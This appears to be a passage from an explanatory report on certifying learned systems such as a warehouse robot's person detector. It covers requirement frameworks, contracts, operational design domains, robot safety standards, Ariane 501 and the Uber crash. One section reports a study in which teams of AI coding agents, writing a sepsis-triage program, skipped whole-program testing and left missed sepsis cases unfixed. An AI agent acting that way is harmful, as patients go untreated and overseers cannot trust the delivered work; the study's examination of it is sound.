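| Data | Checks of the old images and their labels | Still valid for old images; new images and the overall balance need checking |
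| Learning | Record of how the makers trained version 1.0 | Needs replacing |
| Verification | Test results for version 1.0 | Need replacing, though the makers can use many of the same test images |
| Deployment | Trials of the detector on the robot | Braking measurements may remain valid; trials of detection need repeating |

The makers could reuse much of their work on requirements and data, which takes time and expert judgement. They could reuse far fewer of the test results, which are the most direct evidence that the robot stops for people. The test images also lose some of their value with repeated use, because if the makers keep adjusting the detector until it does well on them, its score becomes a poor guide to how it will do on new images.

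Picardi and colleagues hope to keep more of the old evidence by linking the retraining to the safety argument. In transfer learning, developers keep many of a network's layers fixed and retrain only the rest, so evidence about the fixed layers might remain valid. But a detector's output depends on all its layers, so a change in the last layer can make it miss a kneeling worker even if the layers that recognise edges and shapes stay the same. Picardi and colleagues acknowledge they do not yet have a strategy for partly assuring models that learn in steps.

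*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that use AI to act in the physical world, recommends linking each change to the claims, assumptions and tests it affects, rather than recertifying the whole system every time. Minor changes might need only selected tests, while changes to a robot's core behaviour might need a new evaluation of the whole system. This proposal has the same gap as the earlier one, because retraining a person detector may be a minor change for the developers and still alter the robot's core behaviour.

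If version 1.1 fails the test with kneeling workers, its makers could collect more pictures of people kneeling, make kneeling a separate category in the labels, or limit where customers may use the new version. Picardi and colleagues note that there is no guidance on choosing between such options. The quickest would be to approve version 1.1 only for warehouses where nobody kneels in the aisles while a robot is moving. Most of the old safety case could then stay, but somebody at each warehouse would have to keep kneeling workers out of the robot's way.

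## What is an environment assumption, and how does a certificate depend on it?

An environment assumption is a condition that must hold outside the product, like the four on version 1.0's certificate. If the makers of version 1.1 sell it only to warehouses where nobody kneels in the aisles while a robot is moving, their safety case depends on such an assumption, because the detector can't control how people behave. The robot's safety also depends on conditions that may not have been written down, such as a clean camera lens.

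### How facts about the world support a safety claim

People who use a lift want the car to come to their floor, and they don't care what the program in the control cabinet does. The program can only switch a motor and read sensors in the shaft. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, connects the two in a framework that he developed with Pamela Zave, another computer scientist. For requirements, Zave writes, the environment is not the most important thing but "the only thing". The framework uses three sets of statements:

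- R, the requirement, describes what the customer wants to be true in the world once the machine is running.
- S, the specification, describes what the machine must do where it meets the world, such as switching off the motor when a sensor comes on.
- W, the world assumptions, describe what is true of the surroundings whatever the machine does.

The developers then have to show that:

*W, S ⊢ R*

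The symbol ⊢ means that R follows from W and S together, without any further knowledge of the surroundings. (Jackson's article has the letter E in place of W.)

In Jackson's example, a floor sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. A program that switches off the motor as soon as the sensor comes on will leave the car a quarter inch below the floor. If wear lets the car rise 12 inches instead of 8, the car will stop 3.75 inches above the floor and passengers may trip. The program still satisfies S, but W is now false, so R no longer follows.

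The same reasoning applies to the robot, which must stop before it touches a person in its path. Suppose S requires a stop signal within 0.2 seconds of a person coming into view, and the brakes need 0.7 metres to halt the robot from 1.5 metres per second. The robot travels 0.3 metres before it starts to brake, so it needs 1 metre in total. R then follows only if people come into view at least 1 metre ahead, so W must include that condition. A stack of pallets that hides people until they are 0.8 metres away would make the condition false. At 2 metres per second, the robot would need about 1.6 metres, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

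Jackson discusses two reasons W is hard to write. First, it has to describe the surroundings as they will be after the machine arrives, and a new machine often changes them, especially people's habits. Workers who learn that the robot always stops for them may start stepping out in front of it. Second, the physical world is less orderly than a computer, whose makers built it to match its manual. Almost any general statement about the world can have an unlimited number of exceptions. For example, W might say that people enter the aisle only at its ends, but an electrician could climb down into it from the roof.

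Sometimes no program can meet the requirement in its existing environment. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. Ordinary lift equipment can't identify who has left, so somebody would have to change the equipment. Likewise, no detector can find a person behind a rack, so the warehouse may have to move the rack or slow the robot near it.

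### Contracts with an assumption and a guarantee

Most complex products contain parts from several suppliers, and the surroundings of each part include the other parts. Engineers can describe a part's duties with an assume-guarantee contract, written (A, G). Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007), in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, work out the mathematics for computers built into larger machines. A is the set of all possible courses of events in which the assumption holds, and G is the set in which the guarantee holds. If M is the set of courses of events that a component allows, the component satisfies the contract when:

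*M ∩ A ⊆ G*

The guarantee G holds whenever the assumption A does. For the detector, A might be that the light is at least 200 lux, and G that it sends a stop signal within 0.2 seconds of a person coming into view.

The formula doesn't constrain what happens outside A. A detector that ignored everybody at 199 lux would satisfy the contract, and so would one that kept working down to 50 lux. A real detector would probably get worse gradually, but a buyer can't infer that from the contract. This is the formal reason a certificate gives no assurance once one of its assumptions is false.

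A contract (A, G) can replace another contract (A′, G′) if it assumes no more and guarantees no less:

*A ⊇ A′ and G ⊆ G′*

A new detector that needs only 150 lux and signals within 0.15 seconds could replace the old one everywhere. A detector that needs 300 lux could not, even if it signals within 0.1 seconds, because an aisle with 250 lux meets the old assumption but not the new one. The rule is also stricter than a comparison of averages, so version 1.1 could not replace version 1.0 under a contract that allows the detector to miss at most 1 in 10,000 kneeling workers.

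One part of a system can also guarantee what another part assumes. If a lighting controller guarantees 200 lux whenever a robot is in the aisle, the detector's assumption about light is met as long as the controller's own assumptions hold, such as a working electricity supply. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) explains how a company can divide a system among suppliers in this way. It also describes an operation, called the quotient, that calculates what a missing part has to do. If a robot must stop within 1 metre and the detector uses up 0.3 metres of that, the missing part is brakes that can stop the robot in the remaining 0.7 metres.

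Engineers who want some protection after an assumption fails need another contract to provide it. Benveniste and colleagues describe a control unit backed up by a monitoring unit. One contract assumes that the control unit works and guarantees the correct output. The other assumes only that the monitoring unit works and guarantees that a particular dangerous output never occurs. Together, the contracts cover every case except the failure of both units. *Contracts of Reactivity*, from the California Institute of Technology, presents a theory of contracts centred on such reactions to failure. For the robot, an additional contract might limit its speed to 0.3 metres per second whenever the light falls below 200 lux, which would require a light sensor.

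None of this mathematics can reveal an assumption that nobody has put into A.

### Ariane 501, 1996

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off its path about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The system's design, particularly its software, came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

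One part of the software aligned the system before launch. It had no use after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds. On earlier Ariane rockets, this let the launch team restart the countdown quickly if it stopped in its last seconds, instead of waiting at least 45 minutes for a new alignment. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5's launch preparation was different and didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it so that the new rocket would have the same software as its predecessor.

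The alignment software calculated a number related to horizontal velocity and converted it into a 16-bit integer, a format that can't hold a value above 32,767. Seven variables could cause errors in such operations. To limit the computer's workload, the developers protected only four of them. They reasoned that the other three, including this one, either were physically limited or had a large safety margin. On Ariane 4, the number stayed within its limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and about 37 seconds into the sequence the number became too large.

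The specification required the unit to shut down after any such error, so that an identical backup could take over. This makes sense for random hardware failures, but the backup ran the same software and had failed a twentieth of a second earlier. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the force of the air broke up the rocket.

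In terms of W, S and R, the supplier had followed the specification, but the argument depended on a limit on horizontal velocity in W that held for Ariane 4 and not for Ariane 5. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found no justification in the source code for leaving the three variables unprotected, and described the assumption as "essentially obscured, though not deliberately" from outside reviewers. The icing envelope behind the Roselawn accident, by contrast, was published in a rule that anyone could criticise.

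A ground test with simulated signals from the Ariane 5 trajectory would have exposed the error, and simulations after the accident reproduced it. The project partners had agreed to leave that trajectory out of the unit's requirements, which the board considered the main reason nobody ran the test. In simulations of the whole flight, engineers had replaced the real units with software models, partly because they regarded the units as already qualified.

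The board recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it receives, and check each one against the restrictions on the equipment's use. It also wanted to require a declaration of these restrictions for every mission-critical device. If the unit had come with a stated limit on horizontal velocity, an engineer could have compared that limit with the planned trajectory before the launch.

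### Who has to make the assumption true?

Several industries now have formal records of assumptions, which go from a product's maker to the people who control its surroundings.

| Record | Who writes it | Who has to make it true |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions of use for a vehicle component | Component supplier | The company that builds the component into a vehicle |
| Safety-related application conditions on railways | Supplier of the equipment | Train operator or infrastructure manager |
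| Common Criteria objectives for the operational environment | Developer of the IT product | The organisation that installs and runs the product |
| Operational design domain | Developer of the automated system | The system, its user or its operator, depending on the design |

The car industry often develops a component before anyone knows which vehicle will contain it. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, calls such a component a safety element out of context. According to Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026), the supplier makes justified assumptions about the vehicle and derives the component's safety requirements from them. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, a German industry association, describes a safety manual that comes with the component and lists constraints on its use and the work the customer must do to integrate it. *Abbreviations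 and Definitions*, from the chip maker Microchip, requires verification of every assumption of use. For example, a supplier might assume that another part of the car will cut the power if the chip stops responding. If the car has no such part, the car maker has to add one or choose a different chip.

Railway suppliers pass on "safety-related application conditions", which may concern operation or maintenance. Under the European Union Agency for Railways' *Clarification Note on Safe Integration* (2020), which is guidance rather than law, those who run the tracks (infrastructure managers) and the trains (railway undertakings) must comply with each condition or control the risk another way. Nobody may assign a safety requirement to a party that lacks the responsibility and control to meet it. By that rule, the detector's makers could ask the warehouse manager to provide 200 lux, but could not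 rely on a visiting lorry driver to stay clear of the robots.

The agency also warns railways against simply collecting their suppliers' conditions and ticking them off, because some risks arise only when the parts work together. It gives the example of a public authority that buys trains without consulting the company that will run them. That company may then have to work under awkward restrictions that a better design would have avoided.

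The 2024 draft of CENELEC's *EN 50129:2026* (2026), a European standard for railway signalling, has a separate clause on managing application conditions. The standard aims to let authorities in different countries accept a generic product without reassessing it. That acceptance does not cover specific installations, so each railway still has to show that the conditions hold on its own line.

Under Common Criteria, a developer lists security objectives for the product's operational environment, such as a locked server room or trustworthy administrators. The evaluators assume these objectives are met when they assess whether the product is secure. If a customer puts a product that was evaluated for a locked server room in an open office, it is still certified, but the evaluation doesn't show that it is secure there.

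For automated vehicles, the operational design domain (ODD) usually records these assumptions by listing the operating conditions an automated system is designed for. SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for driving automation, includes weather, geography, time of day and traffic in these conditions. ISO 34503 groups the conditions into scenery (such as types of road), environmental conditions (such as rain) and dynamic elements (such as other vehicles). If a feature works only on motorways, the driver may have to keep it switched off elsewhere. A driverless taxi has to recognise for itself when it is about to leave its ODD, although its operator can help by keeping it in the depot during a snowstorm.

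Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025) report in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that the idea has spread to ships, trains and aircraft. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, uses the term "operational domain" for the conditions facing the whole system and "ODD" for those facing the learned component. The developer has to define both. Werner and colleagues found no EASA guidance on how to do so, so they proposed a method and tried it on a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. Their ODD for a learned component includes the range of each condition and its distribution, meaning how often it occurs. Developers use the ODD to check whether their data represent the conditions the component will meet.

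### A learned detector also assumes a mixture

Certifying a learned model requires assumptions about distributions because of the kind of claim developers can make about it. In Jackson's framework, every condition in S must depend only on what passes between the machine and the world. The lift program can check whether a sensor is on, but the detector receives only pixels, and "person" has no definition in terms of pixels. Its developers therefore measure how often it misses people in test images. That miss rate is an average over the particular mix of easy and hard cases in those images.

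Suppose 99 per cent of the detector's encounters with people take place in bright aisles, where version 1.0 misses 1 person in 100,000. The other 1 per cent take place in dim aisles that still have at least 200 lux, where it misses 1 in 1,000. The overall miss rate is:

*0.99 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁵*

This is the familiar figure of 1 in 50,000. The warehouse then moves its most popular goods to the dim aisles, whose share of encounters grows to 20 per cent:

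*0.80 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.20 × 10⁻³ ≈ 2.1 × 10⁻⁴*

| Aisles | Miss rate | Misses in ten million encounters, 1% dim | Misses in ten million encounters, 20% dim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 1 in 100,000 | 99 | 80 |
| Dim but permitted | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Total | | 199 | 2,080 |

The overall miss rate is now about ten times higher, although the detector hasn't changed and the warehouse still meets all four conditions on the certificate. Even if the share of encounters in dim aisles rose only from 1 to 2 per cent, the overall miss rate would rise by half.

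The failure rate of ordinary software can also depend on how often each input occurs, as the braking program's did with the robot's speeds. But its developers could correct the forgotten rule, and a program without faults gives the right output whatever the mix of inputs. A learned detector will probably always miss some people, and more of them in some conditions than in others. Its average miss rate therefore depends on how often each condition occurs, which a list of permitted conditions doesn't specify.

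### Would a finer list help?

The makers could state separate miss rates for bright and dim aisles, so that a warehouse could calculate the overall rate for its own mix. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues mention a similar idea from the car industry in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, in which developers divide an ODD into smaller "µODDs" with limits on safety-relevant quantities. The makers could also raise the certificate's minimum light level to exclude dim aisles. Either change would be well worth making, but the makers would first have to know that light matters so much.

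Dividing every condition in this way soon becomes impractical. Ten conditions with three levels each give 59,049 combinations. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is at most 1 in 10,000 in each combination, the makers would need 30,000 encounters without a miss in each, or about 1.8 billion in total. At ten million encounters a year, collecting them would take 177 years, even if the combinations occurred equally often. Testers could cover every pair of conditions instead of every combination, but they might overlook a failure that occurs only when a worker is kneeling, in dark clothes and in a dim aisle.

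Each combination also covers a mix of cases, so the miss rate in dim aisles may rise if more of the people there are kneeling, even if the light stays the same.

The list may also lack a condition that matters. Kaakai and colleagues use "novelty" for data that lie within every listed range but would have been outside the ODD if it had included another parameter. Their example is a learned component for take-off, whose ODD covers altitude and speed. In one case, the component responds to an aircraft at Mach 0.3 and 14,000 feet as if it were flying at Mach 0.225. Both the speed and the altitude are within the permitted ranges, so checking them against the list would not reveal the problem. In the warehouse, the missing condition might be a newly polished floor that reflects people's legs.

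Limits can also be wrong. In the same example, the specified ODD ends at Mach 0.4, but heavy cargo aircraft can exceed that speed during take-off. If the developers intended to include cargo aircraft, they might discover the mistake only in operation. They also restrict the model's own ODD to altitudes above sea level because they have too little data from lower airports. This is sensible, but another part of the system then has to handle take-offs below sea level.

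The certificate could instead limit the mixture. If dim aisles made up at most 2 per cent of encounters, the overall miss rate would stay at or below about 3 × 10⁻⁵, as long as the miss rates in bright and dim aisles didn't change. But a warehouse manager would find this limit hard to enforce, because estimating the share of encounters in dim aisles may take weeks, while measuring the light in an aisle takes a minute. By the time the manager discovers that the share has reached 20 per cent, the robots will already have been running outside the certificate's conditions.

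Another option is to claim only the worst rate, 1 miss in 1,000, for all permitted aisles. That claim would stay true however the mix of bright and dim aisles changed, but it allows a miss rate 50 times the original average. Finer ODDs are therefore most useful for making known dangers visible, and we still need to know what mix of cases the detector will meet.

### Models whose uses nobody can list

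The makers of a person detector at least know which kinds of conditions to ask about, such as light, speed and posture. The supplier of a general-purpose language model doesn't know what its customers will use it for. One customer may have it read supervisors' notes about closed aisles, while another has it summarise medical records. Each use has its own requirement R and world assumptions W, and customers keep inventing new uses after the model's release.

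The supplier could use the car industry's method by assuming some uses, testing the model for them and telling customers to check that their own use matches. This works well for a chip with a few fixed functions. For a language model, the supplier might assume that supervisors write short notes in English and mention one aisle at a time. That would suit one warehouse but exclude nearly everything else people buy such a model to do. A broader assumption, such as "ordinary business text", would be too vague for anyone to verify.

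Aviation guidance has only begun to address the problem. The second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning classifies large language models as hybrid AI, a category that combines several techniques, and leaves that category to later issues.

It is more practical to certify one application than the model itself. The company that installs the warehouse's system could limit the input to a form with an aisle number and a short note, and accept only "open" or "closed" as output, treating any other answer as "closed". The company could then write down its assumptions about the notes and test the model on real ones from that warehouse. The certificate would cover only this use, and the company would need to run new tests if supervisors changed how they wrote their notes or if it installed a new model.

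## What if safety depends on other machines and on people?

The certificate for version 1.0 allows only one robot per aisle, and the robot's stopping distance of 1 metre is enough only if the person in its way stands still. But the operators of a busy warehouse may want two robots in an aisle, and workers rarely stand still. The robot's safety then depends on how other machines and people move.

### Sharing the floor with people

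Factories traditionally kept people out of a robot's working area while it was running. This ruled out robots for many jobs that also need a person, as ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016) points out. This technical specification, known as ISO/TS 15066, gives guidance for robots and people who share a space. One of its methods, speed and separation monitoring, keeps the robot far enough from people to stop before it reaches them. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) describes the parts of the minimum distance:

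*S = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr*

Sh is how far the person moves while the robot reacts and brakes, Sr is how far the robot moves while it reacts, and Ss is its braking distance. C allows for how far a hand can reach in before the sensor detects it, and the two Z terms allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

The warehouse robot moves 0.3 metres while it reacts and 0.7 metres while it brakes, which takes about 1.1 seconds in total. A standard on placing protective devices, ISO 13855, sets a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, according to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026). At that speed, a person covers 1.8 metres in the same time, so the robot has to start reacting when the person is 2.8 metres away, even without the last three terms. If the robot slows to 0.3 metres per second, 0.7 metres is enough. Robot cells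 can therefore have two zones, like those in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), where a laser scanner slows the robot when someone enters the outer zone and stops it when they enter the inner one.

The person's speed is an assumption about the environment. The researchers in the shared workspace assumed 0.8 metres per second because the space was small. If a worker ran at 3 metres per second, the warehouse robot would have to react at a distance of 4.4 metres. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) criticise the usual assumption that people move at constant speed, because it makes predictions inaccurate and causes unnecessary stops. They propose also measuring how people accelerate.

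Another method, power and force limiting, lets the robot touch people if the contact is gentle enough. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains how a limit on contact force becomes a limit on speed:

*v = F × √((1/mr + 1/mh) / k)*

F is the permitted force, k is the stiffness of the body part, and mr and mh are the effective masses of the robot and the body part. Suppose F is 200 newtons, k is 50,000 newtons per metre and mh is 75 kilograms. A light arm with an effective mass of 5 kilograms could move at 0.41 metres per second, but a loaded warehouse robot of 200 kilograms would have to slow to 0.12, so it is more practical for a heavy robot to keep its distance from people.

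The permitted forces are uncertain. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, explain that ISO/TS 15066 allows contact only up to the onset of pain and sets limits for 29 places on the body. Most of these limits are preliminary because they come from unverified data in earlier literature. Behrens and colleagues tested 28 places on 112 volunteers, increasing the force until it hurt slightly. They left out the neck muscle because a blow there could damage important nerves. Men and women had different pain thresholds in some places, so a suitable limit depends partly on who works near the robot. In another experiment, reported in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, pain began below the specification's limits, which suggests that some of them are too high by its own criterion.

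### Why assessors look at the whole application

Most of ISO/TS 15066 is now part of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) puts the separation distance in a binding annex but includes the contact limits only for information. It also avoids the term "collaborative robot", because only an application can be validated as collaborative. The arm alone counts as partly completed machinery.

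Nelson Shea, who chaired the responsible ISO group and works for a robot maker, explains in *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025) that an application includes the gripper or other tool, the intended use, the task program and the workpiece as well as the arm. An arm that is harmless when it carries a box of paper tissues may be dangerous when it carries a hot metal bolt. Separation monitoring usually isn't part of the arm. Marvel and Norcross describe it in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* as a function of external observer systems in the cell.

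A company that changes the gripper or moves the scanner has therefore changed the application, even if the arm is the same. Nelson Shea warns that many customers who assemble a cell themselves don't realise the standard applies to them. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, also point to new cybersecurity requirements, which matter here because an intruder who raises a speed limit over the network makes the calculated distance too short.

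The standard does not cover driving hazards when a robot is combined with a mobile platform or driverless truck. The warehouse's assessors could use the standard's method of calculating distances, but they would need other standards for the driving.

### Conditional safety certificates

Assessors can examine one cell with a known set of machines, but they can't examine every combination when machines from different makers connect after sale. Farming already has this problem, because some implements can control the tractor that pulls them. Ten tractors, thirty implements and five control terminals would make 1,500 combinations. *WAP* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021, first published in 2015) notes that the products then on sale worked only in particular pairs that their makers had analysed together.

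One proposal is the conditional safety certificate, or ConSert, whose guarantees depend on conditions that machines check during operation. An independent body still examines the safety argument beforehand, but the certificate offers several levels of guarantee, each with its own conditions. Some conditions are demands, which are safety properties that another system must guarantee, much like assumptions in a contract. Others are runtime evidence, which is any yes-or-no check during operation, such as whether the temperature is within its limits. A logical formula connects the conditions to each guarantee, so a computer can work out which guarantees currently apply.

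In their example, a round baler collects cut grass and controls the tractor's speed and steering. When a bale is full, the tractor stops so that the baler can eject it. One hazard is that the tractor starts moving again by itself. The protection against this must meet level d on the agricultural safety scale near houses, where bystanders are common, but only the less demanding level c in other areas. The table below simplifies their three guarantees, with conditions that might apply to each.

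| Guarantee | What the baler may do | Possible conditions |
|---|---|---|
| High | Use all automatic functions anywhere | The tractor guarantees level d |
| Medium | Use all automatic functions in certain areas | The tractor guarantees level c, and its position on a map shows that no houses are near |
| Default | Work without automatic steering or starting from standstill | None |

When the farmer connects the machines, the evaluation starts with those that don't depend on the others. They check their own runtime evidence and pass their guarantees to the machines that depend on them. The baling application comes last and gets the best guarantee whose conditions hold. If the tractor offers only level c and the field is next to a playground, the farmer can still make bales but has to do more of the driving.

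### Two robots in one aisle

Suppose the makers of the warehouse robot use ConSerts to let two robots share an aisle. Each robot sends its position by radio, and each brakes when the other appears to be less than 2.5 metres away. If they approach each other at 1.5 metres per second, each needs 1 metre to stop, which leaves half a metre for errors. With positions accurate to 0.1 metres, the robots risk colliding if a report is more than about 0.27 seconds old.

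The guarantee of full speed in a shared aisle would then depend on one demand, that the partner's positions are accurate to 0.1 metres, and one piece of runtime evidence, that its last report is no more than 0.25 seconds old. If either condition fails, the robot stops. Without the age check, the robot could act on a report that a busy network delivered a second late. The real gap might then be only 0.9 metres when the robots began to brake, and they would collide. The check also requires the robots' clocks to agree. If the partner's clock is half a second fast, a report that is 0.6 seconds old appears to be 0.1 seconds old.

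Since each robot depends on the other, neither can be evaluated first. The makers can solve this by separating position reporting from full-speed driving in a shared aisle. A robot can work out and report its position using only its own sensors, so both robots' reports can be evaluated first. Full-speed driving, which depends on the other robot's reports, can then be evaluated.

If one robot receives new software, its old ConSert no longer covers it. The other robot must fall back to its default guarantee, even though it has not changed. Once an assessor approves a new ConSert with the same guarantee for the updated robot, the pair can return to full speed without anyone reassessing the other robot. Avoiding that reassessment is the main advantage over certifying every pair.

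However, the two makers must mean the same thing by each guarantee. Suppose the old software reports the position of the robot's front bumper and the new software reports its centre, 0.6 metres further back. Both reports may be accurate to 0.1 metres, but the other robot will brake too late. Schneider and colleagues therefore require each industry to standardise the safety properties that its machines exchange.

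Trust and liability are harder to settle. In the tractor example, Schneider and colleagues assume that manufacturers have agreed to make the baling application's maker responsible for the whole combination. That gives this company a reason to consider how the machines work together, but it has to rely on a tractor guarantee that it may not be able to inspect. If the guarantee is false and someone is hurt, the agreement does not by itself determine how the two companies should share the cost. An attacker might also forge a certificate or a position report. Schneider and colleagues leave the link between safety and security, and the problem of incomplete or uncertain information during operation, to further work.

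### The supervisor as an assumption

A design may also rely on a person to step in when the machine fails. In Jackson's framework, this is a world assumption, because the machine can't make the person pay attention.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system's design ruled out emergency braking to reduce the force of a collision and relied on the operator in the driver's seat to intervene.

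The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 45 miles per hour, but the system never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Smart Cities Dive reports that the system recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, looked up about 1 second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact.

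The car was roughly 110 metres away when the system first detected the pedestrian. At the car's speed, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 60 metres to stop. The operator looked up when the car was less than 20 metres away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

It gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. But it also criticised Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Fortune (2019) reports that less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car to one, while other companies used two. The design depended on the operator's sustained attention, and Uber had no effective way to ensure it.

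The same problem could occur in the warehouse. Suppose 50 supervisors watch the robots on screens, and the safety case assumes that they catch nine out of ten people whom version 1.0 misses. Of the 200 misses in ten million encounters a year, they would fail to catch 20. But each supervisor would face only about four misses a year. If long quiet periods reduced their success rate to one in ten, they would fail to catch 180. A test in which supervisors expected failures would not reveal this. Version 1.1 might make supervision harder, because each supervisor would face fewer than three misses a year.

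Even an attentive supervisor may not be able to act in time. If a robot is moving at 1.5 metres per second and its supervisor takes 1.5 seconds to press the stop button, the robot travels 2.25 metres before it starts to brake, which is too late for someone who steps out 2 metres ahead. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes more generally that human intervention offers limited protection when operators lack information, time or authority.

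Recent proposals still rely on supervision. *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a company's proposal for authorising robots, suggests that a robot could earn a degree of autonomy after at least 400 supervised hours, with at most 0.25 interventions per 100 hours. That allows one intervention in ten 40-hour weeks, so supervisors would have little reason to stay alert. An inattentive supervisor would also intervene less, which would make the robot's record look better. The proposal also counts incidents, which would reveal some missed interventions. Eide and Holt acknowledge that nobody has tested whether these thresholds are right.

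### When the partners are AI agents

Language models can also work as agents, which run commands and use other tools to complete a task. Companies increasingly combine several agents into a team, but developers usually test a model's safety with a single agent. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated whether safe behaviour carries over from one agent to a team of agents that use the same model.

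In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers tested each program on 100 patient records, 28 of which were sepsis cases. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of these cases, which meant 27, and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching 27 cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents could not meet both goals and had to choose between safety and cost.

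In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models from Anthropic. In a second task, agents wrote a program to recommend 50 out of 90 news articles, which required choosing between avoiding misinformation and attracting more views. The table shows how far the teams' average safety scores fell below those of single agents, in percentage points. The score is the share of sepsis cases caught in the first task and the share of recommended articles free of misinformation in the second.

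| Model | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap in one task and the smallest in the other. A model's results as a single agent therefore don't show how safely a team will behave, and neither do a team's results on a different task.

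Agents in teams tended to keep to their own part of the program. They were less likely to test the complete program, to discover that it missed sick patients, or to fix the problem once they found it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. In a statistical analysis, these behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the average gap in the sepsis task but only 16 per cent in the news task, so other causes must matter. The researchers caution that they only observed these behaviours, so the percentages don't prove cause and effect.

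Asking agents to review one another's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. The best remedy combined a safety document for the whole system with a safety lead, a coding agent with authority to change any part of the program. In the sepsis task, this raised the teams' average score by 32 points, while single agents scored 24 points higher than ordinary teams. The safety lead's role is similar to that of the maker of the baling application, who takes responsibility for the whole combination.

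All the models came from one company, and Srinivasan and colleagues designed the tasks so that safety and business goals conflicted. The gaps may therefore be much larger or smaller in ordinary work. The results still show that a certificate for one agent should not automatically cover a team of identical agents.

### When partners add safety

Other machines can also make a system safer if they check it independently. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking while its experimental system was driving. The NTSB found that this removed a layer of protection, and that Uber restored it after the crash by making these functions available again.

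The warehouse could add a laser scanner that stops the robot whenever anything comes too close at shin height. The scanner doesn't need to recognise people, so it would probably catch most of the kneeling workers whom version 1.1 misses, but it would also stop the robot for boxes and other harmless objects. If the scanner misses 1 person in 1,000, and its misses are unrelated to the detector's, version 1.0 and the scanner would together miss 1 person in 50 million. If 2 per cent of the detector's misses have a cause that also makes the scanner miss, such as a stack of pallets that hides the person, the combined rate is about 1 in 2.4 million, which is still about 48 times lower than the detector's rate alone.

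The scanner needs its own connection to the brakes to keep the two checks separate. If it sent its stop signal through the detector's computer, the signal would be lost whenever that computer froze.

The makers can also limit the harm from a failed partner by designing the robot to be safe at low speed on its own, and letting it go faster only while its partners' reports are good. A simple timer can detect when those reports stop. It is much harder to recognize when the robot's own detector has started to miss people.

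## How do learned systems leave their certified conditions, and can they tell?

The warehouse detector scores each camera image, and the score is low both when the aisle is empty and when the detector has overlooked someone. The robot can therefore leave its certified conditions without any sign of trouble in its records.

### How data shift around a locked model

Distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers used to train and test a model and the data it meets in use. Statisticians split the probability of meeting an input x with a correct answer y into two factors:

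*P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)*

P(x) is how often each kind of image occurs, and P(y | x) is how likely each answer is to be right for a given image. Either factor can change while version 1.0 stays locked.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. The move of popular goods into dim aisles, which made the overall miss rate ten times higher, was a covariate shift. Another can occur in winter, when many workers put on hooded coats. A picture of a hooded worker still shows a person, but the detector receives many more such pictures than in summer.

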